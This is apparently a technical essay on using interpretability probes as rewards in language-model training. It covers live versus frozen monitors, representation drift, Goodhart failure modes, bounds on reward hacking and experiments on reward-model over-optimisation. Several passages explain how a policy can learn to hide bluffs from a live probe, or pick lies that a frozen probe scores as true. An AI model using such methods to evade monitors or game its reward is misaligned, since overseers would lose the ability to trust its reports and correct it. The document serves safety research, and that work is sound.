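The block is less secure for models that don't reason in words. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) discusses methods in which each reasoning step outputs a continuous vector instead of a token. Suppose a policy computes such a vector $s_\theta(x)$ without any randomness, and developers pass it directly to a frozen copy. The score is then $g(h_{\theta_0}(x, s_\theta(x)))$, and the chain rule gives

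$$\nabla_\theta\, g(h_{\theta_0}(x, s_\theta(x))) = \left(\frac{\partial s_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial g}{\partial s}$$

which is generally not zero, although $\theta_0$ never changes. A frozen copy makes the score term vanish only if the copy's input is sampled.

Even so, reasoning in vectors doesn't automatically let gradients reach the monitor. Policy-gradient methods use the ratio of an output's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, and *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) points out that this ratio is hard to define for hidden vectors. It adds Gumbel noise, so that each reasoning vector is a random blend of tokens with a known probability density. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) also uses this noise and treats it, rather than the token, as the action. Training then makes the noise that led to a good answer more likely. The score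 still enters training only as a number, so gradients don't pass through the monitor.

But a copy that reads these vectors receives blends that match no actual word. There are far more possible blends than sentences, people can't read them, and the copy's training included nothing like them. A fixed score on such input would probably be easier to exploit than a fixed score on text, even without a gradient.

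### Comparing different weights

Some training methods don't use backpropagation at all. An evolutionary method creates several slightly different versions of the policy's weights, measures the average reward of each, and moves towards the versions that did best. In symbols, with random noise $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a step size $s$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[J(\theta + s\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{s}\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\varepsilon\, J(\theta + s\varepsilon)\big]$$

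This is the policy-gradient formula, except that the method samples weights instead of replies. The method needs only the value of $J$ for each sampled set of weights, so it never differentiates the probe.

In the toy example, the evolutionary method can compare two versions of the policy that differ only in $\varphi$, one 0.5 above the starting value and one 0.5 below it. Their live probes score the bluff at 0.41 and 0.21, so their expected rewards are 0.607 and 0.503. The difference gives a slope of 0.104, almost the same as the 0.105 from backpropagation. The method therefore pushes $\varphi$ up, and the policy learns to hide its bluffs from a live probe without any gradient passing through the probe. With a frozen copy, both versions earn 0.55 and the slope is zero.

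So blocking the gradient path doesn't protect a live probe here, whereas a probe on a frozen copy is protected because its score for a given reply stays constant. Ordinary policy-gradient training avoids the problem because all the replies it compares in one group come from the same weights. The comparison can show that one reply scores better than another, but not that the same reply would have scored better with different activations.

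Developers can make such comparisons by hand. If they train ten models with different settings and keep the one with the best live-probe score, they are selecting among weights, which favours a model whose activations happen to suit the probe. Fel and colleagues mention a related risk in ordinary training, where developers adjust rewards or settings in response to misbehaviour they observe.

The table shows how the three properties combine in different set-ups. The last row is for set-ups where developers replace the frozen copy with the current policy from time to time.

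| Set-up | Scorer's weights fixed | Gradient path blocked | Same output keeps its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through a live probe | No | No | No |
| Policy gradient with a live probe | No | Yes | No |
| Evolutionary method with a live probe | No | Yes | No |
| Backpropagation through a fixed image reward model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy gradient with a frozen copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
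| Policy gradient with a copy that developers refresh | Between refreshes | Yes | Between refreshes |

### Representation drift

The toy example is unrealistic in one important way. It gives the policy one parameter for the choice of reply and another for the activation on the bluff. In a real network, the same weights affect both, so an update that makes honest replies more likely will usually change the activations on other text too. This side effect is representation drift, which for a given text is the difference

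$$\Delta h(x,y) = h_\theta(x,y) - h_{\theta_0}(x,y)$$

A linear probe's raw score changes by $w \cdot \Delta h$, so drift affects the probe only if it has a component along $w$. For the sentence whose frozen score was 0.82 and live score 0.38, the drift was $(-0.8, 0.4)$. With $w = (2, -1)$, this lowered the raw score by 2. A drift of $(0.4, 0.8)$ is just as long but would have left the score unchanged. So large drift need not ruin a probe, as Fel and colleagues also found when they measured it.

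Any training can cause drift, whether or not it uses a probe or passes gradients through one. In its essay on intentional design, Goodfire calls this kind of change over time perhaps the most challenging problem for using interpretability in training, because a tool that works at the start may be out of date by the end.

For a live probe, drift changes the reward even when the developers detach the score. To first order, one policy-gradient update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the live score of a reply $y$ by

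$$\Delta r(x,y) \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta r(x,y;\theta) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y';\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

The method does not push the dot product towards higher scores or hold it at zero, so it can be positive, negative or zero. If the drift raises every reply's score by the same amount, it does not affect an algorithm such as GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. If it raises the scores of bluffs more than those of honest replies, it can change which replies training favours.

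Suppose, in the example, that each update towards honesty also raises $\varphi$ slightly because the two share weights. Once $\varphi$ passes about 1.4, the bluff's live score is above 0.8 and the slope on $\ell$ turns negative. Training then makes the policy bluff more, even though no gradients passed through the probe and $\varphi$ rose only as a side effect. Fel and colleagues write that detachment "does not freeze the reader", and that training against a live probe can teach a policy to evade it whether or not the developers detach the score.

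With a frozen copy, the bluff scores 0.3 wherever $\varphi$ drifts. The slope on $\ell$ is always $0.5\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability of the honest reply, so it never changes sign. Freezing adds this property to ordinary policy-gradient training. The policy's own activations still drift, which may affect a probe that reads them later, but the drift can't change the reward.

This protection lasts only as long as the copy stays the same. If developers refresh the copy every few hundred updates, all of the policy's drift since the last refresh affects the reward at once. They might have good reason to refresh it, since an old copy lacks facts that the policy has learned, but they would lose some of the protection the frozen copy was meant to provide.

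### Goodfire's argument, step by step

The reasoning in Prasad and colleagues' announcement can be set out in four premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. No gradient passes through the probe to the policy.
2. Drift in the policy's activations cannot alter the score of a given reply.
3. The average reward can therefore rise only if the policy's text changes.
4. Text that scores well is good text.

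If all four hold, the policy can earn more reward only by writing better text, which is the conclusion Goodfire wants.

Training gradients cannot reach the monitor if the frozen copy reads sampled tokens and the training method uses the score only as a number. Both conditions held in Goodfire's experiment. Gradients could reach the monitor if the policy generated images, or text blended with the Gumbel-softmax, even with all the monitor's weights frozen.

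Drift cannot alter a reply's score if the copy, the probe and the rule for combining token scores stay fixed and the copy always gets the same context with that reply. The pressure on the reply can still change. Prasad and colleagues aimed for a 60:40 ratio of corrections to retractions and kept adjusting the weight of this constraint during training, so the overall incentive to write a correction could change while the probe's score for it stayed the same. GRPO has a similar effect because it compares each reply with others from the same group, which improve during training.

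The premise that only changed text can raise the reward then follows from arithmetic. For a fixed prompt, write $\pi_0$ and $r_0$ for the probabilities and scores before training, and $\pi_T$ and $r_T$ for those after it. The change in expected reward splits exactly into

$$J_T - J_0 = \sum_y (\pi_T - \pi_0)\, r_0 + \sum_y \pi_T\, (r_T - r_0)$$

The first sum comes from changed text and the second from changed scores. Suppose training raises the honest reply's probability to 0.9 while the bluff's live score drifts from 0.3 to 0.5. The expected live reward rises from 0.55 to 0.77, with 0.20 of the increase coming from the text and 0.02 from the drift. With a frozen copy, the second sum is zero, and the change in text alone raises the reward to 0.75. The prompts also have to stay the same, because easier questions can raise the average without any change in the policy.

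These guarantees are useful because, with a frozen copy, developers know that any rise in reward comes from changes in the text, which people or other models can check. With a live probe, the reward might rise only because the activations have changed, and nobody could tell from the reward alone.

The premise that high-scoring text is good text differs from the others because analyzing the gradient can't establish it. If the labels in the toy example are swapped, so that the bluff scores 0.8 and the honest reply 0.3, every derivative stays the same, the path is still blocked, and drift is still just as harmless, but the slope of 0.125 now pushes the policy toward bluffing. The gradient depends on the scores and the probabilities, not on which reply is honest. Whether the copy's probe ranks the policy's replies correctly, including the strange ones that training may lead to, has to be tested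 on that probe and those replies.

Blocking the gradient path may still help, because a policy without derivatives has a harder time finding text that fools the copy, and the image experiments support this. But that affects only how fast the policy finds such text. If the text exists and the policy writes it even occasionally, the text term will reinforce it. Fel and colleagues say in their November paper that the policy can't defeat a frozen reader by changing its own representation, but "it can still be gamed through the text it is shown".

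In the research paper, Prasad and colleagues base their argument on the experiment's result rather than on gradients. They say that in this experiment it was easier for the student to learn the behaviour than to evade the probe. This is the right kind of claim, and checks that don't use the reward probe, such as a grader with web search, can test it.

The announcement makes a stronger claim, that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't show this, because a policy scored by a frozen copy gets no reward for changing its own representations, just as the slope on $\varphi$ in the toy example is zero. If $\varphi$ doesn't change under those conditions, training put no pressure on it, so the result doesn't show how easily it could have changed. To compare how hard the two are to change, experimenters would have to reward both kinds of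 change, for instance by training one policy through a live probe and another with a frozen copy, then checking the text and activations of each.

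## How a fixed score fails when it is optimised

With a frozen copy, the policy can raise the reward only by changing its text, but the change may make the text worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure with different causes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Freezing the copy doesn't prevent the first three. It helps with adversarial failures, but only by preventing the policy from raising the reward through changes to its activations alone.

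### Regressional: choosing lucky errors

Selecting replies with high scores also selects errors that happen to raise the score. A truthfulness probe might give a true sentence 0.8 and an equally true paraphrase 0.7 because the frozen copy processes the two wordings differently. The highest-scoring reply out of many is probably better than average, but its wording probably also raises its score more than average.

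Suppose a reply's true quality $V$ and the probe's error $X$ are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The developers see only the proxy $U = V + X$. They sample 100 replies and keep the one with the highest $U$. The standard deviation of $U$ is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the largest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average, so the chosen reply scores about $2.51 \times 1.41 = 3.55$. To find its true quality, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that splits the score in proportion to the variances. With both means at zero it is

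$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The two variances are equal here, so the expected true quality is half of 3.55, or about 1.77. With a perfect scorer, the chosen reply would have had a quality of 2.51.

The developers still do much better than the average reply, whose quality is 0. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post by Garrabrant that the paper expands, describes this as the most benign kind of failure, because the highest-scoring option still has the highest expected quality. With a more accurate probe, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the chosen reply's score falls to 2.80 but its expected quality rises to 2.24.

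*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about this effect. For a reward probe, the main practical danger is that developers overstate their progress, reporting 3.55 when the true value is 1.77. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests measuring the result with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first. A second probe on the same frozen copy may well share the first probe's errors, so a grader with web search would be a better choice.

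Freezing the monitor makes its errors repeatable without making them smaller. A sentence that the probe scores too highly gets the same inflated score every time the policy writes it, so further sampling never averages the error out. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which is doubtful for a probe, whose errors are likely to cluster in particular kinds of text.

### Extremal: leaving familiar text

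A probe can rank ordinary replies well and fail on the unusual ones that training leads to. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this failure. In one, model insufficiency, the scorer learned a rule that was roughly right for the examples it had. Suppose exact dates usually appeared in true sentences in the probe's labelled biographies. A linear probe cannot represent a feature that signals truth only up to a point, so a biography with three exact dates in every sentence may score higher still, although nearly all of them are invented. The observer probe of O'Neill and colleagues has the same type of weakness, as it rated repetitive text as well supported.

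The other version is a change of regime, where the relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure changes in the new region. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is too strong for the instrument. The same might happen with a frozen copy reading text that switches language every few words, if its activations on that text no longer separate true from false along the probe's direction.

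*Goodhart Taxonomy* includes a geometric example in which moderate optimisation helps but extreme optimisation doesn't. To fill in some numbers, suppose that score $U$ and quality $V$ are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, and that no reply can exist outside the circle $U^2 + V^2 = 16$. Replies that score 2 have an average quality of about 1.6. The highest possible score is 4, where quality is 0. Anyone who samples enough replies and keeps the one with the highest score will end up near that point, even though score still predicts quality among ordinary replies.

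Gao and colleagues think extremal failure is the main reason true reward eventually fell in their experiments. Freezing the scorer doesn't prevent this failure, because the policy's text still changes during training. If the probe's examples came from the starting policy, as Goodfire's did, they match the rollouts best before training, and the match can get worse with every update. The KL penalty addresses this mismatch more directly than freezing does.

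### Causal: copying the signs of truth

Suppose the starting policy words half of its claims confidently and hedges the other half. If 80% of the confident claims and 50% of the hedged ones are true, 65% are true overall. Confident wording correlates with truth because having learned a fact makes the policy more likely both to state it correctly and to word it confidently. A probe might pick up the confident wording and reward it.

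If developers use this probe to filter claims and publish only the confident ones, 80% of what they publish is true. If they use it as a reward, the policy can drop its hedges, so that all its claims sound confident but still only 65% are true. Confident wording did correlate with truth, but rewording a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses this contrast as a test for causal failure, which disappears when people only select among existing cases instead of intervening to raise the score.

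Policy-gradient training selects among sampled replies and changes the policy to produce more like them. The selection may do little to favour true replies, because GRPO compares replies to the same question. On any one question the policy either has the fact or lacks it, so confident wording may be a poor guide to which of its replies is true. Using a frozen copy does not solve this problem, because confident wording has the same effect on the copy's activations whether or not the policy has grounds for it.

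### Adversarial: a policy with its own goals

None of the failures so far requires the policy to have goals. In adversarial failure, an agent has different goals from the developers and takes account of how they measure it when it acts. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of people in colonial India breeding cobras to collect a bounty on them.

Suppose a policy has an aim its developers wouldn't approve of, and has worked out that a truthfulness probe scores its replies. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, the policy has two ways to lie without losing reward. It might learn to represent its lies differently, so that the probe scores them as true, or it might choose lies that the probe would score as true anyway. Using a frozen copy's activations prevents only the first. A policy that started as the same model as the copy might be good at the second, since it processes text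 in much the same way.

Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial failures because their models, based on GPT-3, were not capable enough to produce them. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable models. *Goodhart Taxonomy* offers little remedy beyond keeping the measure secret, which it describes as unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* calls this category too broad to be very useful. The cobra effect supports that criticism. Manheim and Garrabrant define it as a regulator giving an agent an incentive tied to the measure, and their definition covers any policy trained on a probe.

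### Rare replies with enormous scores

In the best-of-100 example, the error followed a normal distribution, so very large errors were extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that much worse can happen when they are less rare. They too write the proxy as $U = V + X$, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay:

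$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{ax} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

The theorem applies when the starting policy's proxy rewards have a finite mean and are heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. In that case, for any target for mean proxy reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The proof builds such a policy. Choose a threshold $t$ and make replies that score above $t$ more common, until they appear with probability $c/t$. Each scores more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

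$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{\Pr(U > t)}$$

Suppose the starting policy's scores exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and take $c = 10$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the new policy writes an extreme reply 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.16 nats. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it writes an extreme reply once in 100,000 times and achieves the same gain in mean score with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail is normal instead, the logarithm in the divergence grows like $t^2/2$, so the divergence grows like $ct/2$ and is about 5,000 nats at $t = 1{,}000$.

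Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality $V$ has a light tail, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the starting policy has about the same average quality. Such a policy can therefore earn an enormous reward with almost no improvement in quality, and its KL penalty is tiny. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem doesn't require $V$ and $X$ to be independent, but it does require the reward to depend only on the finished text, a condition that a frozen monitor meets exactly. It proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that real training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to find one of them. They also found no clear sign of heavy tails in practice. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model, the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of tokens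 with high rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence.

Light tails alone don't make a proxy safe. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption, and they give an example of how much harm a mild violation can do. In the example, quality is standard normal. The scorer is exact for replies of quality above 1 or below −1, but for the mediocre replies in between it has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. This scorer is right on average at every level of quality, yet nearly every reply that scores above 6 is a mediocre one with a large positive error, because replies whose true quality is above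 6 are far rarer. A truthfulness probe could easily have the same problem if it is accurate on plain truths and plain falsehoods but erratic on half-truths.

Other work also finds that the tail matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores, so optimising harder lowers quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives a larger penalty for making rare replies common. For a broad class of tails, this rules out unlimited gains in reward at a fixed divergence.

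### A score between 0 and 1

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A probe that ends in a sigmoid can't have a heavy-tailed score, because no reply scores above 1. In Goodfire's experiment, the probes from Prasad and colleagues output probabilities, which the reward multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic.

The limit on a bounded score is easy to derive. When training turns the starting policy $\pi_0$ into $\pi$, some replies gain probability and others lose it. The total amount moved is the total variation distance, TV. At best, all of it moves from replies that score 0 to replies that score 1, so the average score can't rise by more than TV. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits TV in terms of the KL divergence:

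$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_0) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows a rise of at most 0.1, and 0.0003 nats allows about 0.012. This limit holds for any training method because it depends only on the policies before and after training. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the general version for bounded rewards, but calls boundedness unrealistic because most reward models output an unbounded number. A probe with a sigmoid does have a bounded output.

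The bound limits how much the score can rise, but it doesn't ensure that a higher score means better replies. Suppose a policy has two replies to a question, one true and one false, and writes each half the time. The probe wrongly scores the false reply 1 and the true one 0. If training shifts the probabilities to 60% false and 40% true, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats and the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, almost exactly as much as the bound allows. Accuracy falls from 50% to 40%. Because accuracy also lies between 0 and 1, the bound limits how far it can fall too, but a KL divergence of 0.02 nats still allows a drop of 0.1.

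Few training runs stay that close to the starting policy. The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, so a 200-token reply that averages 0.01 nats per token has moved 2 nats. At that distance the bound is 1, so it sets no limit. A different inequality is tighter at large distances, but at 2 nats it still allows a rise of 0.93. Picking the best of 100 replies moves the policy by at most $\ln 100 - 0.99$, or about 3.6 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than this kind of selection for the same improvement.

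Averaging over prompts can also hide large changes on a few of them. If a policy stayed the same on 99% of prompts and moved 2 nats on the rest, its average divergence would be only 0.02 nats. Its average score could rise by at most 0.01, but on the affected prompts it could go from nearly always honest to nearly always bluffing.

The bound holds only if developers apply the sigmoid to each reply's score before averaging. They may be tempted to use the raw score $w \cdot h + b$ as the reward instead, because the sigmoid flattens differences between good replies: raw scores of 5 and 7 become 0.993 and 0.999. Mroueh proves a replacement bound of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ for raw scores whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The $\sigma$ is roughly the spread of scores under the starting policy. With $\sigma = 3$ and a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the average raw score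 could rise by up to 0.6. But developers would first have to establish that the tails are light enough, and ordinary samples contain few of the extreme replies that matter.

Applying the sigmoid after averaging doesn't help either. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed scores, maximising a bounded function of the average reward minus a KL penalty leads to policies with almost no gain in quality. One reply in 100,000 can raise the average raw score to 10, and $\sigma(10)$ is 0.99995. If the sigmoid is applied to each score before averaging, that reply adds at most 0.00001 to the average.

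Using the probability that a claim is false keeps the score bounded, but that probability can't reflect that a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong birthday. Bounding the score also doesn't make training gentle, because GRPO divides by the spread within each group. Scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 therefore push the policy exactly as hard as 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

### Proxies that can't be hacked

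These limits concern how far a bad proxy can lead a policy astray. One could instead ask for a proxy that never does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this a formal definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be a policy's expected proxy and true rewards. The proxy is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

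$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected value never lowers the true one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, it is unhackable.

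The condition is much harder to meet for a language model than for the robot in this example, because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, while a language model's policy is a set of probabilities. Suppose a question has three possible replies, two true and one false. The probe scores the true replies 0.9 and 0.7 and the false one 0.1, so it ranks both true replies above the false one and its AUROC is a perfect 1. A policy that always writes the 0.7 reply is always right. A policy that writes the 0.9 reply 90% of the time and the false one 10% of the time is right only 90% of the time, but its average score is higher, at 0.82, so the probe is hackable.

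Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are nearly unavoidable. If the set of policies includes every small adjustment of the probabilities around some policy, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. For replies to a single question, the first option requires the score to be a rescaled copy of the true reward. The theorem still applies when the policy is kept close to its starting point, because even a small KL budget allows small adjustments in every direction. The proof assumes a finite environment and a fixed reward. A frozen monitor that scores replies of limited length meets both conditions, so a realistic frozen probe is almost certainly hackable.

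Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. For example, training on the three replies above would probably end with the policy always writing the reply that scores 0.9, and that reply is true. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more lenient definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and call it hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the starting policy on the true reward. By this definition, the probe with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 is not hackable, and the probe that scored two replies in the wrong order does not qualify as a proxy.

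Since perfect proxies are unattainable, Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the policies or limiting the optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of a highly capable agent. In this model, maximising a proxy without restraint leads to catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But under certain conditions, even a crude proxy improves on the starting point if optimisation is weak enough.

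How weak depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model replies whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a proxy built from $M$ comparisons between pairs of replies. They prove that a policy with a KL budget of $K$ nats can gain at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

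in true reward, where $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p$ at 1%, a thousand comparisons justify a budget of about 3 nats, and a hundred thousand justify 7.6. Beyond that, more optimisation can't raise the guaranteed ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

A probe on a frozen copy doesn't fit this model well. In the model, labels on some replies provide no information about any others, but a probe uses features that the copy learned in pretraining, so a few thousand labels may be enough for it to generalise to many new claims. The safe budget for a probe could therefore be larger than the formula gives. Finding it would require checking the true quality of replies at increasing distances from the starting policy, because a good AUROC on the starting policy's replies establishes only the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues assume.

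## What experiments on reward models show about over-optimisation

Experiments on ordinary reward models have measured how far a policy can move from its starting point before the true reward falls, and which remedies help. The results are directly relevant to frozen monitors because a reward model, like a frozen monitor, normally gives any reply a fixed score and passes no gradient to the policy. Policies often over-optimise reward models anyway, so these properties are not enough to prevent exploitation.

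### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment at OpenAI in 2022. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It scored pairs of replies from a GPT-3 policy, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the better one. They collected 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each.

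The experiments optimised the proxy score through reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, and through best-of-$n$ sampling, which has the policy write $n$ replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With each method, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The best-of-$n$ result is more informative about a frozen copy, because the method uses no gradient and changes no weights. This means the starting policy could already write the replies that fooled the proxy, and drawing enough samples was sufficient to find them.

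### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. With the gold score set to 0 at the start, it followed these curves for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the early rise and $\beta$ the later fall, and each method has its own values of both. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.)

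Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score then peaks at $d = 2$, where it equals 1 and the KL divergence is 4 nats. Best-of-$n$ has a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at $n \approx 150$. The best of 10 samples would already score 0.83, the best of 1,000 would score 0.95, and the best of 60,000 would score only 0.66. The whole gain would disappear at 16 nats, but reaching that point would take about 24 million samples, because each further nat requires almost three times as many.

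Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, and the curve's prediction held.

The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly with distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it peaks at 20 nats with a gold score of about 1.8 and returns to zero at about 148 nats. The curve can't be right very close to zero distance, where its slope is infinite. The two methods look much more similar when gold score is plotted against proxy score instead of KL divergence, and in that comparison reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure of which training method has optimised harder against a scorer.

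### What size and data changed

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the true reward began to fall. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew. Even a small change in $\beta$ can move the peak a lot. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example above moves the peak from 20 nats to 41.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data made a substantial difference, but going through the same data four times instead of once had no effect.

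The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring about stronger policies, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both policies were far weaker than current models.

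In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues returned to the effect of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took 128 new prompts, with 8,192 replies per prompt, and found the $n$ at which best-of-$n$ gave the highest gold score. With $M$ comparisons, this peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as they had predicted from a theoretical bound. This growth is very slow. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 0.38, and another tenfold increase raises it by 0.34.

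For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The pattern held when label noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. But every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered only two prompts, and the benefit of more labels can't be separated from the benefit of more prompts. The researchers also didn't train a policy. They used best-of-$n$ and reweighted sampled replies to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

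### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two related methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons by making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one. The researchers trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the KL constraint was loose, the models often produced their best summaries after only a quarter of the training data.

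Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, although a parabola in $d$ fitted them about as well. The similarity suggests that over-optimisation has as much to do with limited and imperfect labels as with the network that turns them into a score.

DPO also defines an implicit reward, whose accuracy is how often it ranks the preferred reply higher. For DPO and a related method, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the quality of the summaries. Developers who choose a probe for its AUROC may face the same problem.

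### When the scorer reverses an update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) examines how a bad score affects a single update. It uses a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the group's scores, so a reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If a proxy scores a bad reply above that average, training reinforces it.

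As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's latest replies fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. The proxy's weights had not changed, so the accuracy fell because the policy had moved to replies that the proxy couldn't rank.

The proposed remedy applies directly to probes, because it assumes a score of the form $w \cdot h + b$. If someone changes $w$ by a small vector $\delta$, the advantage of reply $j$ changes by $\delta \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average activation vector. This change can't exceed the length of $\delta$ times the length of $h_j - \bar h$. The smallest change in $w$ that could reverse the sign of the advantage $A_j$ is therefore

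$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

Suppose two replies score 0.2 above the average, but the first has activations at a distance of 1 from the group's average and the second at a distance of 10. Then $\Delta$ is 0.2 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so a much smaller error in the probe could reverse the update for the second, more unusual reply.

Ono and colleagues multiply each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the two replies in the example get weights of 0.75 and −1.5. The negative weight makes the unusual reply less likely even though it scored above average.

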